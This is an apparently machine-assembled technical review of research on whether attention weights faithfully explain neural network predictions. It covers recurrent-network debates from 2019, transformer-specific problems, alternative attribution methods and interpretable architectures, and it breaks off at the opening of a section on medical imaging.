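| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative reviews | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AG News, world | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes, positive cases | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
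| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their order is close to random, which Jain and Wallace concede may lower τ. But the same noise should weaken every comparison, and on every dataset except SNLI, gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. The simple encoder's weights also matched both measures much better on the same texts. This test can't rule out strong agreement on the few most important words, and nobody has established how high τ must be before a heatmap counts as reliable.

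### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and replaced only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and took the median change in the output. For the film review that the model scored 0.01, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight.

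They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the score remained 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the score.

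The encoder is the probable cause. Suppose a text has three words, and the BiLSTM has mixed their information so thoroughly that the three vectors carry evidence of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 for a positive verdict. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 2.00. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is 2.07. The heatmap highlights the first word in one case and the last in the other, but the sigmoid function turns the sums into probabilities of 0.881 and 0.888, which differ by less than 0.01. No choice of weights could take the sum below 1.9 or above 2.1, so the encoder has almost determined the verdict before attention is applied.

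If the encoder instead keeps the information from each word separate, the evidence might be 2.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The first set of weights again gives 2.00, but the second gives 0.74, so switching to the second set lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.68.

Later work supports this account. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained recurrent networks to keep the vectors at different positions more distinct, the attention weights became more faithful, according to the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022).

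The Diabetes data were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the search found only fairly similar alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the record are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction changes when those words lose their weight. Records of patients without diabetes have no such words, and the search succeeded easily for them.

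### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In the three-word example, removing the first word's weight of 0.8 and rescaling the other two to 0.5 each leaves the sum at exactly 2.00. Serrano and Smith ran this kind of test on trained models in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). Their test was easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's because it asked only whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, not whether those vectors still correspond to single words.

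Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings for films (IMDB), products (Amazon) and businesses (Yelp). In one design, the last attention layer weighs whole sentences. The table shows how often the decision changed when the researchers erased the sentence with the highest weight, and when they erased another sentence at random.

| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Changed without the top sentence | Changed without a random other sentence |
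|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The sentence with the highest attention weight clearly matters more than a random one, so the weights are informative. But at least 85% of decisions stayed the same when that sentence was removed, even in texts of only a few sentences. This is partly because evidence overlaps. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

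To allow for overlap, Serrano and Smith erased items cumulatively, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of the chosen class. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Overlap cannot easily explain this difference, because they tested both rankings on the same texts and model.

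With both rankings, the decision often changed only after a very large number of removals. In several combinations of model and dataset, at least half of the texts kept their original label until all or nearly all of the weights had been removed. Some of these models spread attention over hundreds of words but gave sizeable weights to only a few, so the weights of the words that a heatmap would highlight had been removed long before the decision changed. An explanation that includes hundreds of words is also of little use to a reader.

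The result again depended on the encoder. Decisions changed much sooner when each vector could draw on only two neighbouring words on either side, and sooner still without any encoder. In models without one, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions. But their test counts only changes of the final label, so it would miss the effect of a high-weight word that raised the probability of the rating that came second.

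### The case against the search for alternative weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights.

They first objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the encoder's vectors, and training adjusts the encoder, the attention layer and the final layer together. The search bypasses the attention layer and feeds in weights that this layer might never produce for any text. It shows that the final layer can give nearly the same output with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace concede in their paper that such weights may be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

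The search also starts over for each text, which gives it great freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that this succeeds. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the search had put all the weight on one arbitrary word.

Their other objection was that an explanation need not be unique. They wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If "brilliant" and "moving" would each be enough for a positive verdict, a heatmap that highlights "brilliant" is not wrong merely because another could highlight "moving". Jain and Wallace had already considered this possibility and argued that the model should then highlight every such reason, though they granted that some users may be content with one sufficient reason.

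In their joint retrospective, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recount how the dispute continued online. Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention identifies the one that the model used. That question is hard to answer from a heatmap. An explanation can be right even when alternatives exist, but the possibility of several causes doesn't show that the highlighted word is one of them.

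The pair "waste" and "was" illustrates the difficulty. The word "was" is no reason by itself to call a film bad, but its vector may well contain information from the negative words nearby. A high weight on "was" may then correctly show where useful evidence is stored, even though the evidence came from a different word.

### Four tests for a particular model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to show when attention might explain a given model's predictions. They applied the tests to BiLSTMs on six of the original two-label datasets.

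"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether learned attention weights improve a model's predictions. It compared standard models with versions that gave every word the same weight, using F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. Equal weights reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The drops were smaller on AG News (0.964 to 0.960), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934) and SST (0.831 to 0.822). The paper concluded that the two news datasets were poor test cases, because a model that performs about as well without learned attention weights can't be used to test whether useful weights explain its predictions.

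This removes 20 Newsgroups, the source of the weakest correlations, from the evidence against attention. But the correlations of about 0.4 on Diabetes and Anemia remain, and attention helps on both tasks. A heatmap from the AG News model could also mislead readers, because it would look as informative as any other even though equal weights do almost as well.

Another test measures how much the weights vary by chance. Training starts from random numbers, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different starting points. The weights for a given text stayed fairly similar on SST, but on Diabetes the weights for patients without the disease differed widely between runs, which made the alternatives found by the search less remarkable. High variation can also count against attention, because if retraining gives a similar prediction with a different heatmap, the heatmap describes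 at most that one trained network, and a doctor should not take it as a finding about the patient. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge this second reading in their joint account.

To replace the text-by-text search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model that had to imitate the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, its training loss was

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

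Here a is the new model and b is the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. The new model has its own encoder and attention layer and must work for every text, so it answers the objection that the attention weights were not produced by a trained model.

Such models exist. With λ at 0.001, the IMDB model reached an F1 of 0.905, and its attention weights differed from the original model's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. On Diabetes, the same setting reduced F1 to 0.690, and the weights could differ by only about 0.41 without a loss of accuracy. Training an alternative model was therefore harder than the text-by-text search had suggested, but on most of the datasets the weights could change considerably before the predictions did.

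The remaining test uses attention weights from one model in a simpler one. The simpler model processes each word without access to its neighbours, then combines the results using those weights. If the weights pick out informative words, the simpler model should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
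| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the original BiLSTM worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, which is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't distribute attention arbitrarily. The alternative weights performed far worse on three datasets but caused no loss of performance on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the unbalanced labels and to a few telling words that an alternative model can hardly avoid. They also note that the alternative weights stayed somewhat closer to the originals on Anemia than on the other datasets.

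The guide test, however, measures whether attention weights help a simple network that sees one word at a time, which is different from whether they are faithful to the model that produced them. The alternative IMDB model classified reviews as accurately as the original with the same kind of weights that reduced the simple network's score to 0.700. The alternative model's encoder had presumably moved the evidence to the positions that received the most attention. Those weights could accurately describe where that model gets its evidence and still be useless to the simple network. Conversely, weights that guide the simple network well show that the highlighted words help to predict the label, but the BiLSTM may have combined those words with much other information.

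### What counts as an explanation

Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. If an explanation has to be plausible, it can succeed even when other explanations exist, and only human judges can say whether it does. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace consulted no human judges. If an explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives matter. When a model can reach the same prediction with many different sets of attention weights, a reader can't understand the model by looking at the weights.

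*Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives the example of a system that predicts rain and gives the anger of the god of thunder as its reason. If it really predicts rain for that reason, the explanation is faithful but implausible, and the designers urgently need to know.

Even if an explanation is taken to mean a faithful one, neither experiment fully settles whether it must be unique. The text-by-text search keeps the original vectors but inserts weights that the attention layer did not compute. The trained alternative computes its own weights, but from different vectors, so it is a different model. It is evidence against the original heatmap only if two models with matching predictions reason alike, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in Wiegreffe and Pinter's work. If the two models reason differently, each heatmap could be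 faithful to its own model.

A trained BiLSTM computes exactly one set of attention weights for any one text, and nobody disputes that the model uses them. Researchers disagree about whether a word with a high weight can be called responsible for the prediction. Calling it responsible implies that the prediction would have been different without the word, or with less attention to it, so a prediction that stays the same after such changes contradicts the claim. Bibal and colleagues describe a more radical objection by Grimsley and colleagues, who hold that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because their effect on the output can't be isolated from the rest of the network.

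### What the exchange settled

In their joint account, Jain and Wiegreffe say that both sides wanted faithful explanations of single predictions and that both found alternative weights, though with different degrees of success. They now agree that attention in recurrent networks of this type can faithfully explain a prediction under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model. The Diabetes results fit this view well, since alternative weights were hard to find with either kind of search for patients who had the disease. The blanket claim in each paper's title is therefore too strong, but anyone who presents a heatmap as the reason for a decision still has to show that the conditions hold for that model.

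The correlation results were not in dispute in 2019, but later work questioned how much they prove. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods, including LIME, and found only slight agreement among any of them. If established methods disagree with one another, a poor match between attention and one of them may be due to that method rather than to attention. The better match between gradients and leave-one-out in the original study weakens this objection but does not remove it.

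The narrower claim that attention finds informative vectors has more support. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information the vectors at each attention rank contain about the model's output. For BiLSTMs with the kind of attention used in most of the 2019 tests, the rankings by attention and by information had an average correlation of 0.92, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks. The correlation fell by at most 0.09 in models trained to attend differently. But the calculation pools all texts in a dataset, so it provides little evidence about any particular heatmap, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't connect the vectors to the input words.

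Researchers still use the 2019 tests, sometimes in a weaker form. *CVTA* (2026), a model that predicts irregular time series, has attention weights over its input variables. Its designers followed Serrano and Smith's method, removing either the three variables with the highest weights or the three with the lowest. Removing the lowest three had almost no effect on the error, and they concluded that the weights are faithful. The text classifiers of 2019 would also have passed much of this test, because their high weights usually mattered more than their low ones. They did badly when attention was compared with a second ranking, which the *CVTA* test doesn't include.

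Researchers also have not agreed on which test to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight published criteria, which differ even in how they remove part of an input. Some delete words, while others substitute baseline values or restore pixels to a blurred image.

How well attention weights reflect the importance of inputs can vary by task, even for a single design. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-voice detection, attention weights tracked the measured effect of removing inputs when the task was to detect replayed recordings, with a correlation of 0.62. When the task was to detect synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The heatmaps were equally stable in both settings. For synthetic speech, attention weights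 were consistently higher for one branch of the network, even though removing it made the detector more accurate.

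## Why attention weights differ from importance in transformers, 2020 to 2026

The 2019 tests mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. Language models have since moved to the transformer, a design from 2017 that applies attention in every layer. Bibal and colleagues report an early sign that the older results might not carry over. When Vashishth and colleagues changed the learned attention weights, it made little difference in recurrent networks that classify a single text, but it did considerable damage in transformers and in tasks that involve two texts, such as translation.

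Transformers need their attention weights, but several features of their design make it hard for a reader to tell from those weights which words mattered.

### Many layers and many heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. In every layer, it computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The layer compares the query of token i with the key of each token j to get attention scores, converts the scores into weights, and uses the weights to mix the values. It then adds the mixture to token i's existing vector (a shortcut called a residual connection) and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Each layer runs the attention step several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights.

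The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a text of 50 tokens gives 1,275 weights per head and 183,600 in all. The usual heatmap shows only 50 values. Whoever makes it has to pick a layer and a head, or average over them, and what it shows depends on that choice.

Averaging attention across heads also hides differences between them. In BERT, a transformer from Google that reads the whole text at once, Clark and colleagues found that some heads attend to the objects of verbs, others to the articles of nouns or to the earlier word that a pronoun refers to. Bibal and colleagues count this as a global explanation, one that describes how a model handles grammar in general. It doesn't explain why the model classified a particular review as negative.

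### Positions that no longer stand for one word

In the recurrent networks of 2019, the encoder mixed information between words before attention acted. In a transformer, attention itself mixes the information, and every layer mixes it further. For example, if the first layer processes the text "not bad" and builds the vector at "bad" from 70% "bad" and 30% "not", then a weight of 0.8 on that position in the second layer is partly a weight on "not".

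In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vectors deeper in the network, and found that self-attention strongly mixes each token with its context. They could still recover the original word at a position by applying a learned linear map to its vector and finding the nearest word vector. A heatmap that labels a position "bad" therefore names the right word, but the vector there also contains information from the surrounding words.

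Brunner and colleagues also found that, within a single layer, part of the attention weights may have no effect on the output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a sum of 2.0, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token ranks first in one case and last in the other, yet the rest of the network receives the same number. Real values are long vectors, which leaves less room for such swaps, but swaps always exist once a text has at least two more tokens than each value has coordinates. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cannot influence the prediction. This resolves the ambiguity within a layer but does not address the mixing.

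### Weight without size

The "what a waste" example showed that a word can have a weight of 0.844 and still add nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) account for this in transformers by measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α f(x)‖, instead of the weight α alone, where f(x) is the transformed vector that the head adds to the sum. By this measure, a token with a lower weight can rank higher. For example, a token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a token with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.60.

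This correction takes little extra compute, since the model already calculates all these numbers, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also measures only each vector's length, not its direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions would both look important even though they cancel in the sum.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token contains anything a head could use. Xiao and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the weight goes to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they mean. They called this an attention sink.

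Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered the attention-sink effect while measuring how attention declines with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the average weight on a token was 0.0014 at 95 places back and about 0.040, some 29 times as much, at 100 places back. Under their sampling method, a distance of exactly 100 landed on the start of the text, so they excluded it. A heatmap of these weights would make the opening token look like the main reason for almost any output. If that token's vector is short, the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues would show that its large weight adds little.

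A model can also learn to put high attention weights on meaningless tokens. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Bai and colleagues on this problem, which is called combinatorial shortcuts. If every document in a collection contains the same meaningless tokens A, B and C, the attention layer can give more weight to A in positive texts and to B in negative ones, because it processes the document before it sets the weights. The vector for A then comes to resemble the vector for "good", and A gets a high weight.

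### Missing sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an item counted for or against the answer. Suppose two items have evidence values of −1 and 3 and attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, a positive verdict. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the first item, even though it counts against that verdict and removing its term would raise the sum to 1.2.

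Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they removed the item with the largest explanation weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its original answer fell. If it rose, the item had been lowering that confidence, and they counted a violation. They removed items in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero and replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results.

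In transformers, the item that raw attention highlighted most worked against the model's answer almost half the time (a violation rate of 0.454), hardly less often than an item picked at random (0.468). In recurrent and convolutional models, the rate was 0.309, against 0.425 for random picks. The transformer architecture may not explain this difference, because both transformers in the study, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, while the other models mostly worked on text. However, violations generally became more common as the team added layers to the simpler text models.

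The most-attended items still tended to matter as a group. When Liu and colleagues removed them in groups, the transformers' confidence fell by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random groups. The single most-attended item, however, was a poor guide to what supported the answer.

### Raising the weights on purpose

If attention weight measured importance, putting more weight on useful tokens should help the model. Dangal and Shakya tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, because other researchers had suggested that these tokens help a model use earlier context. Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token before softmax, in all layers and heads. With a constant of 2, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in Meta's OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

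GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse, by up to 5 percentage points.

In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted new commas at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while inserting random words at random places lowered it by 0.029. They explain the results of both experiments by arguing that a new comma gives the model a new vector to compute with, while extra attention to an existing comma only repeats what its vector already contains. On this view, the tokens help through their content, which fits the argument from size above. The comma comparison is weak support, though, because the inserted tokens differed in position as well as identity.

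The intervention has limits too. The largest model tested had 3.2 billion parameters, and all were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, although much of the missing benefit is at distances of 40 to 90. The LLaMA results come from only two random seeds per model. Pushing every head uniformly could also help some heads while disrupting others.

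They also argue that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their own figures don't support this. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. These models ranked the right name above all the distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. Retrieval was worse where attention had fallen further, as we would expect if the two were linked. Three models are too few to establish a link, and GPT-2 is only a tenth of the size of the others, but the comparison is no evidence against one.

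### Combining weights across layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to deal with mixing in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Attention rollout traces each position back through the layers to the input. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the steps. One averages the weights over the heads of each layer to get a table Ā, and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection that carries each vector forward:

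Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I

One then multiplies the tables of all the layers. For "not bad", suppose the weights are as follows.

| Layer and position | Weight on "not" | Weight on "bad" | Share of "not" after mixing with I | Share of "bad" after mixing with I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "bad" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, "bad" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

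The share of "not" in the final vector at "bad" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The raw weight in the last layer is only 0.2.

The other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between an input token and a later vector. With d layers and n tokens, its computation grows as d²·n⁴, compared with d·n² for rollout. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, those expressions equal 14.4 billion and 120,000. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, dismisses flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

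According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), both methods agree with gradients better than raw attention does. But rollout assumes that vectors combine in proportion to the attention weights. It ignores the vectors' size and sign, and everything the feed-forward networks do in between. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore applies words such as "influence" only to the propagation that rollout encodes, not to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also doesn't use the model's output, so it produces the same map whichever answer one wants to explain.

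Liu and colleagues' tests on transformers allow a direct comparison. The table includes two methods that use gradients with respect to the input instead of attention. A good explanation has few violations, and removing the items it ranks highest greatly reduces the model's confidence.

| Method | Violation rate | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.136 |
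| Attention × size of vector | 0.423 | 0.146 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Input × gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 |

Correcting for size helped a little. Rollout was slightly better than raw attention on sign but much worse at finding items the answer depended on. Only combining attention with gradients made a large difference. These gradients show whether slightly more attention to an item would raise or lower the answer's score. They require a second computation for one chosen answer, so the resulting heatmap is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to something the model produces while computing its answer.

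Both the sign and the size of the gradient help reduce violations. Liu and colleagues also tested them separately on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. The violation rate was 0.40 for raw attention, 0.27 with only the gradient's sign, 0.25 with only its size, and 0.06 with the full gradient. Size alone lowered the rate even though it contains no information about direction, so some of the violations must have come from ranking the wrong item first.

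### Training the weights to mean more

Other researchers changed the model instead of how they interpreted it. Bibal and colleagues describe two methods that Mohankumar and colleagues tried for making the vectors in recurrent networks more distinct. One forces the vectors at different positions to be orthogonal, and the other adds a reward for diversity to the training objective.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked at the link between each vector and its own word. Nothing in a classification task encourages a network to preserve that link, since only the label counts. One of their remedies adds a penalty to the training loss,

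(δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

where e_t is the word's vector before the encoder, h_t the vector after it, T the number of words and δ the strength of the penalty. Another remedy trains the network to guess masked words as a side task.

To show what goes wrong without such a penalty, they also passed the vector at each position through the final layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. In the ordinary model for AG News, the average position gave a probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would be neutral. The vector for nearly every word, even an uninformative one, already contained enough information to produce the prediction, so it hardly mattered which words received the most attention. The penalty brought the average down to 0.615.

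The weights then mattered more. On IMDB film reviews, shuffling them lowered the ordinary model's F1 score by 13.4 points on a 100-point scale, and lowered the score of the model with the penalty by 43.3. The penalty also reduced normal performance from 88.3 to 87.1, and by at most 1.7 points on the other datasets in the main results. However, a prediction that collapses when the weights change shows only that the weights were necessary. It could still rest on words that a heatmap presents in a misleading way, and Tutek and Šnajder themselves say the method is not foolproof. The method may also weaken in deeper networks, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. In a preliminary trial with a three-layer network, shuffling lowered the score by 21.3 points with the penalty and 1.4 without.

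Changes that make heatmaps easier to read may not make them more accurate. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues found that training for sparse weights, which highlight only a few words, generally lowered agreement with other measures of importance. Pruthi and colleagues showed that training can lower the weight on words that a model still uses.

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, keep the attention weights but have the model learn a second number for each item, a gate g between 0.05 and 1 that depends on both the query and the item. Each item then adds α·g·v to the sum, where α is its attention weight and v is its value. The products α·g do not have to sum to 1, so the model can reduce an unhelpful item's contribution without increasing the others'. For example, two passages with attention weights of 0.5 and gates of 0.9 and 0.4 would contribute 0.45 and 0.20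 times their values.

Yu and Ha tested the gates on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several passages. Without being trained on which gates should be high, the model produced an average gate of 0.89 for passages that supported the answer and about 0.5 for distractors. This suggests that attention had been drawing on many passages that were related to the question but didn't help answer it. The gates raised a score for how high the model ranks supporting passages only from 0.911 to 0.914, and in some of the other tasks they made no difference or worsened performance. Yu and Ha offer the gates as a way to improve predictions, not to explain them. As an explanation, α·g would still omit the size and sign of v.

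### Models whose output is a weighted sum

RETAIN, the model for heart failure, kept its contributions readable by weighting simple vectors. Backpack models bring a similar idea to language. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each token in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors", which stay the same in every text. A transformer reads the text, but its only job is to supply weights. The model predicts the next token from the sum

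o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the token at position j. A linear layer turns o_i into a score for each possible next token. Each sense of each earlier token therefore adds an exact amount to each score, with its size and sign, and no sense vector contains anything from neighbouring words.

One sense of "science" favours "fiction", another "replication" and a third "settled", so the senses are not dictionary meanings. For many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", one sense favoured "he" or "she". When Hewitt and colleagues set that sense to zero, the average ratio between the probabilities of the two pronouns fell from 4.34 to 2.88, where 1 would mean no bias.

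A Backpack has to be larger than a transformer to predict text as well. One with 170 million parameters about matched a transformer with 124 million, but it took longer to train and scored lower on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) compared models of equal size, with about 70 million parameters. The transformer had a perplexity of 21.09 and the original Backpack 24.60; lower perplexity means better prediction.

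Their own version reached 23.52 by allowing negative weights, which let context count against a sense rather than just give it no weight. In a sentence about finance, for example, the river sense of "bank" received a weight of −0.50. The general pattern was less tidy. Setting all negative weights to zero in the trained model raised perplexity to 350, but the damage was no greater after words with many meanings than after other words. Their version's advantage over the original design also shrank from 4.4% to 2.5% as the models grew to 350 million parameters, and at that size the transformer was still clearly ahead.

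Skianis and colleagues checked the contributions by removing single terms from the sum, and each score changed by exactly the predicted amount. This meets the agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues set for faithfulness, but only for that intervention. Deleting a word from the text makes the transformer compute new weights for all the others, so the old contributions no longer predict the result. RETAIN had the same limitation.

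The sum also doesn't explain why the transformer produced those weights, so the step that computes them remains unreadable. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't consider Backpacks, or any other architecture, inherently interpretable. Gao and colleagues add that fixed sense vectors may be too rigid where meanings interact, and that researchers have evaluated most designs of this kind only at small or moderate scale.

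### Whether to use attention at all

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova ask why researchers should use attention to explain predictions when other methods were designed for that purpose. They observe that most papers in the debate aim to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. One method that does this is leave-one-out, which the 2019 tests also used. Another multiplies each input by its gradient. If a model computes 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the inputs are 3 and 0, the gradients are 2 and 5, which ranks the second input higher. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and 0, the amounts each input added to the result. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient over steps between a blank input and the real one, because a gradient can be close to zero where the model already assigns its prediction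 a very high probability.

Input-importance methods take account of the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one point along it. These methods need little code and often only one extra pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also point to translation, where researchers first began reading attention as explanation. Even there, Ding and colleagues found that input-importance methods aligned words better than attention did. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers who judged attention by comparing it with gradients don't use the gradients instead.

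This argument is strong for the developer they have in mind. It gives less support for choosing any particular method, and they decline to recommend one. They concede that removing words produces unnatural inputs, that some of the methods have proved unreliable, and that scores for single words can hardly explain a deep network in full.

The main reply is that these methods disagree with one another. Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among explanation methods, both in a BiLSTM and in DistilBERT, a small transformer. A developer who gives up attention must still choose among conflicting rankings, with no accepted way to tell which is right. In Liu and colleagues' tests on recurrent and convolutional models, input × gradient and integrated gradients had violation rates of 0.121 and 0.095, far better than attention's 0.309. But in the two transformers, one method did worse than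 random and the other only slightly better. These results don't make attention weights more faithful, but they mean that the alternative Bastings and Filippova propose also needs testing on each model.

Bibal and colleagues give a more practical answer. The model learns its attention weights anyway, so using them as an explanation would remove the need for a separate tool, and the dispute has already prompted attempts to fix attention's faults as an explanation. Their survey shows how much researchers disagreed by 2022. Thorne and colleagues got better explanations from LIME than from attention, which in effect supports Bastings and Filippova. Vashishth and colleagues say that whether attention explains a decision depends on the task. Others object to the tests, including Ju and colleagues, who agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter in opposing substituted weights. Most of these papers rely on one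 or two tasks that the researchers chose themselves, so it is hard to say who is right about transformers in general.

Vashishth and colleagues asked human judges whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to a prediction, and the judges largely agreed with one another. Several teams later trained attention to match words that people had marked. In the studies Bibal and colleagues reviewed, this often improved accuracy too, and they regard such supervised attention as promising where an explanation has to be plausible as well as faithful. However, the training secures only plausibility, because a model can learn to focus its attention on the words people would choose and still base its answer on vectors that mix in information from the rest of the text.

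## Attention heatmaps in medical imaging, 2018 to 2026

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A digital scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels but usually has only one diagnosis for the whole slide. Attention makes it possible to train on such data, and it produces a heatmap without extra work. This convenience largely explains why attention maps are still common in medical imaging years after the 2019 dispute over text classifiers.

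### One label for thousands of patches

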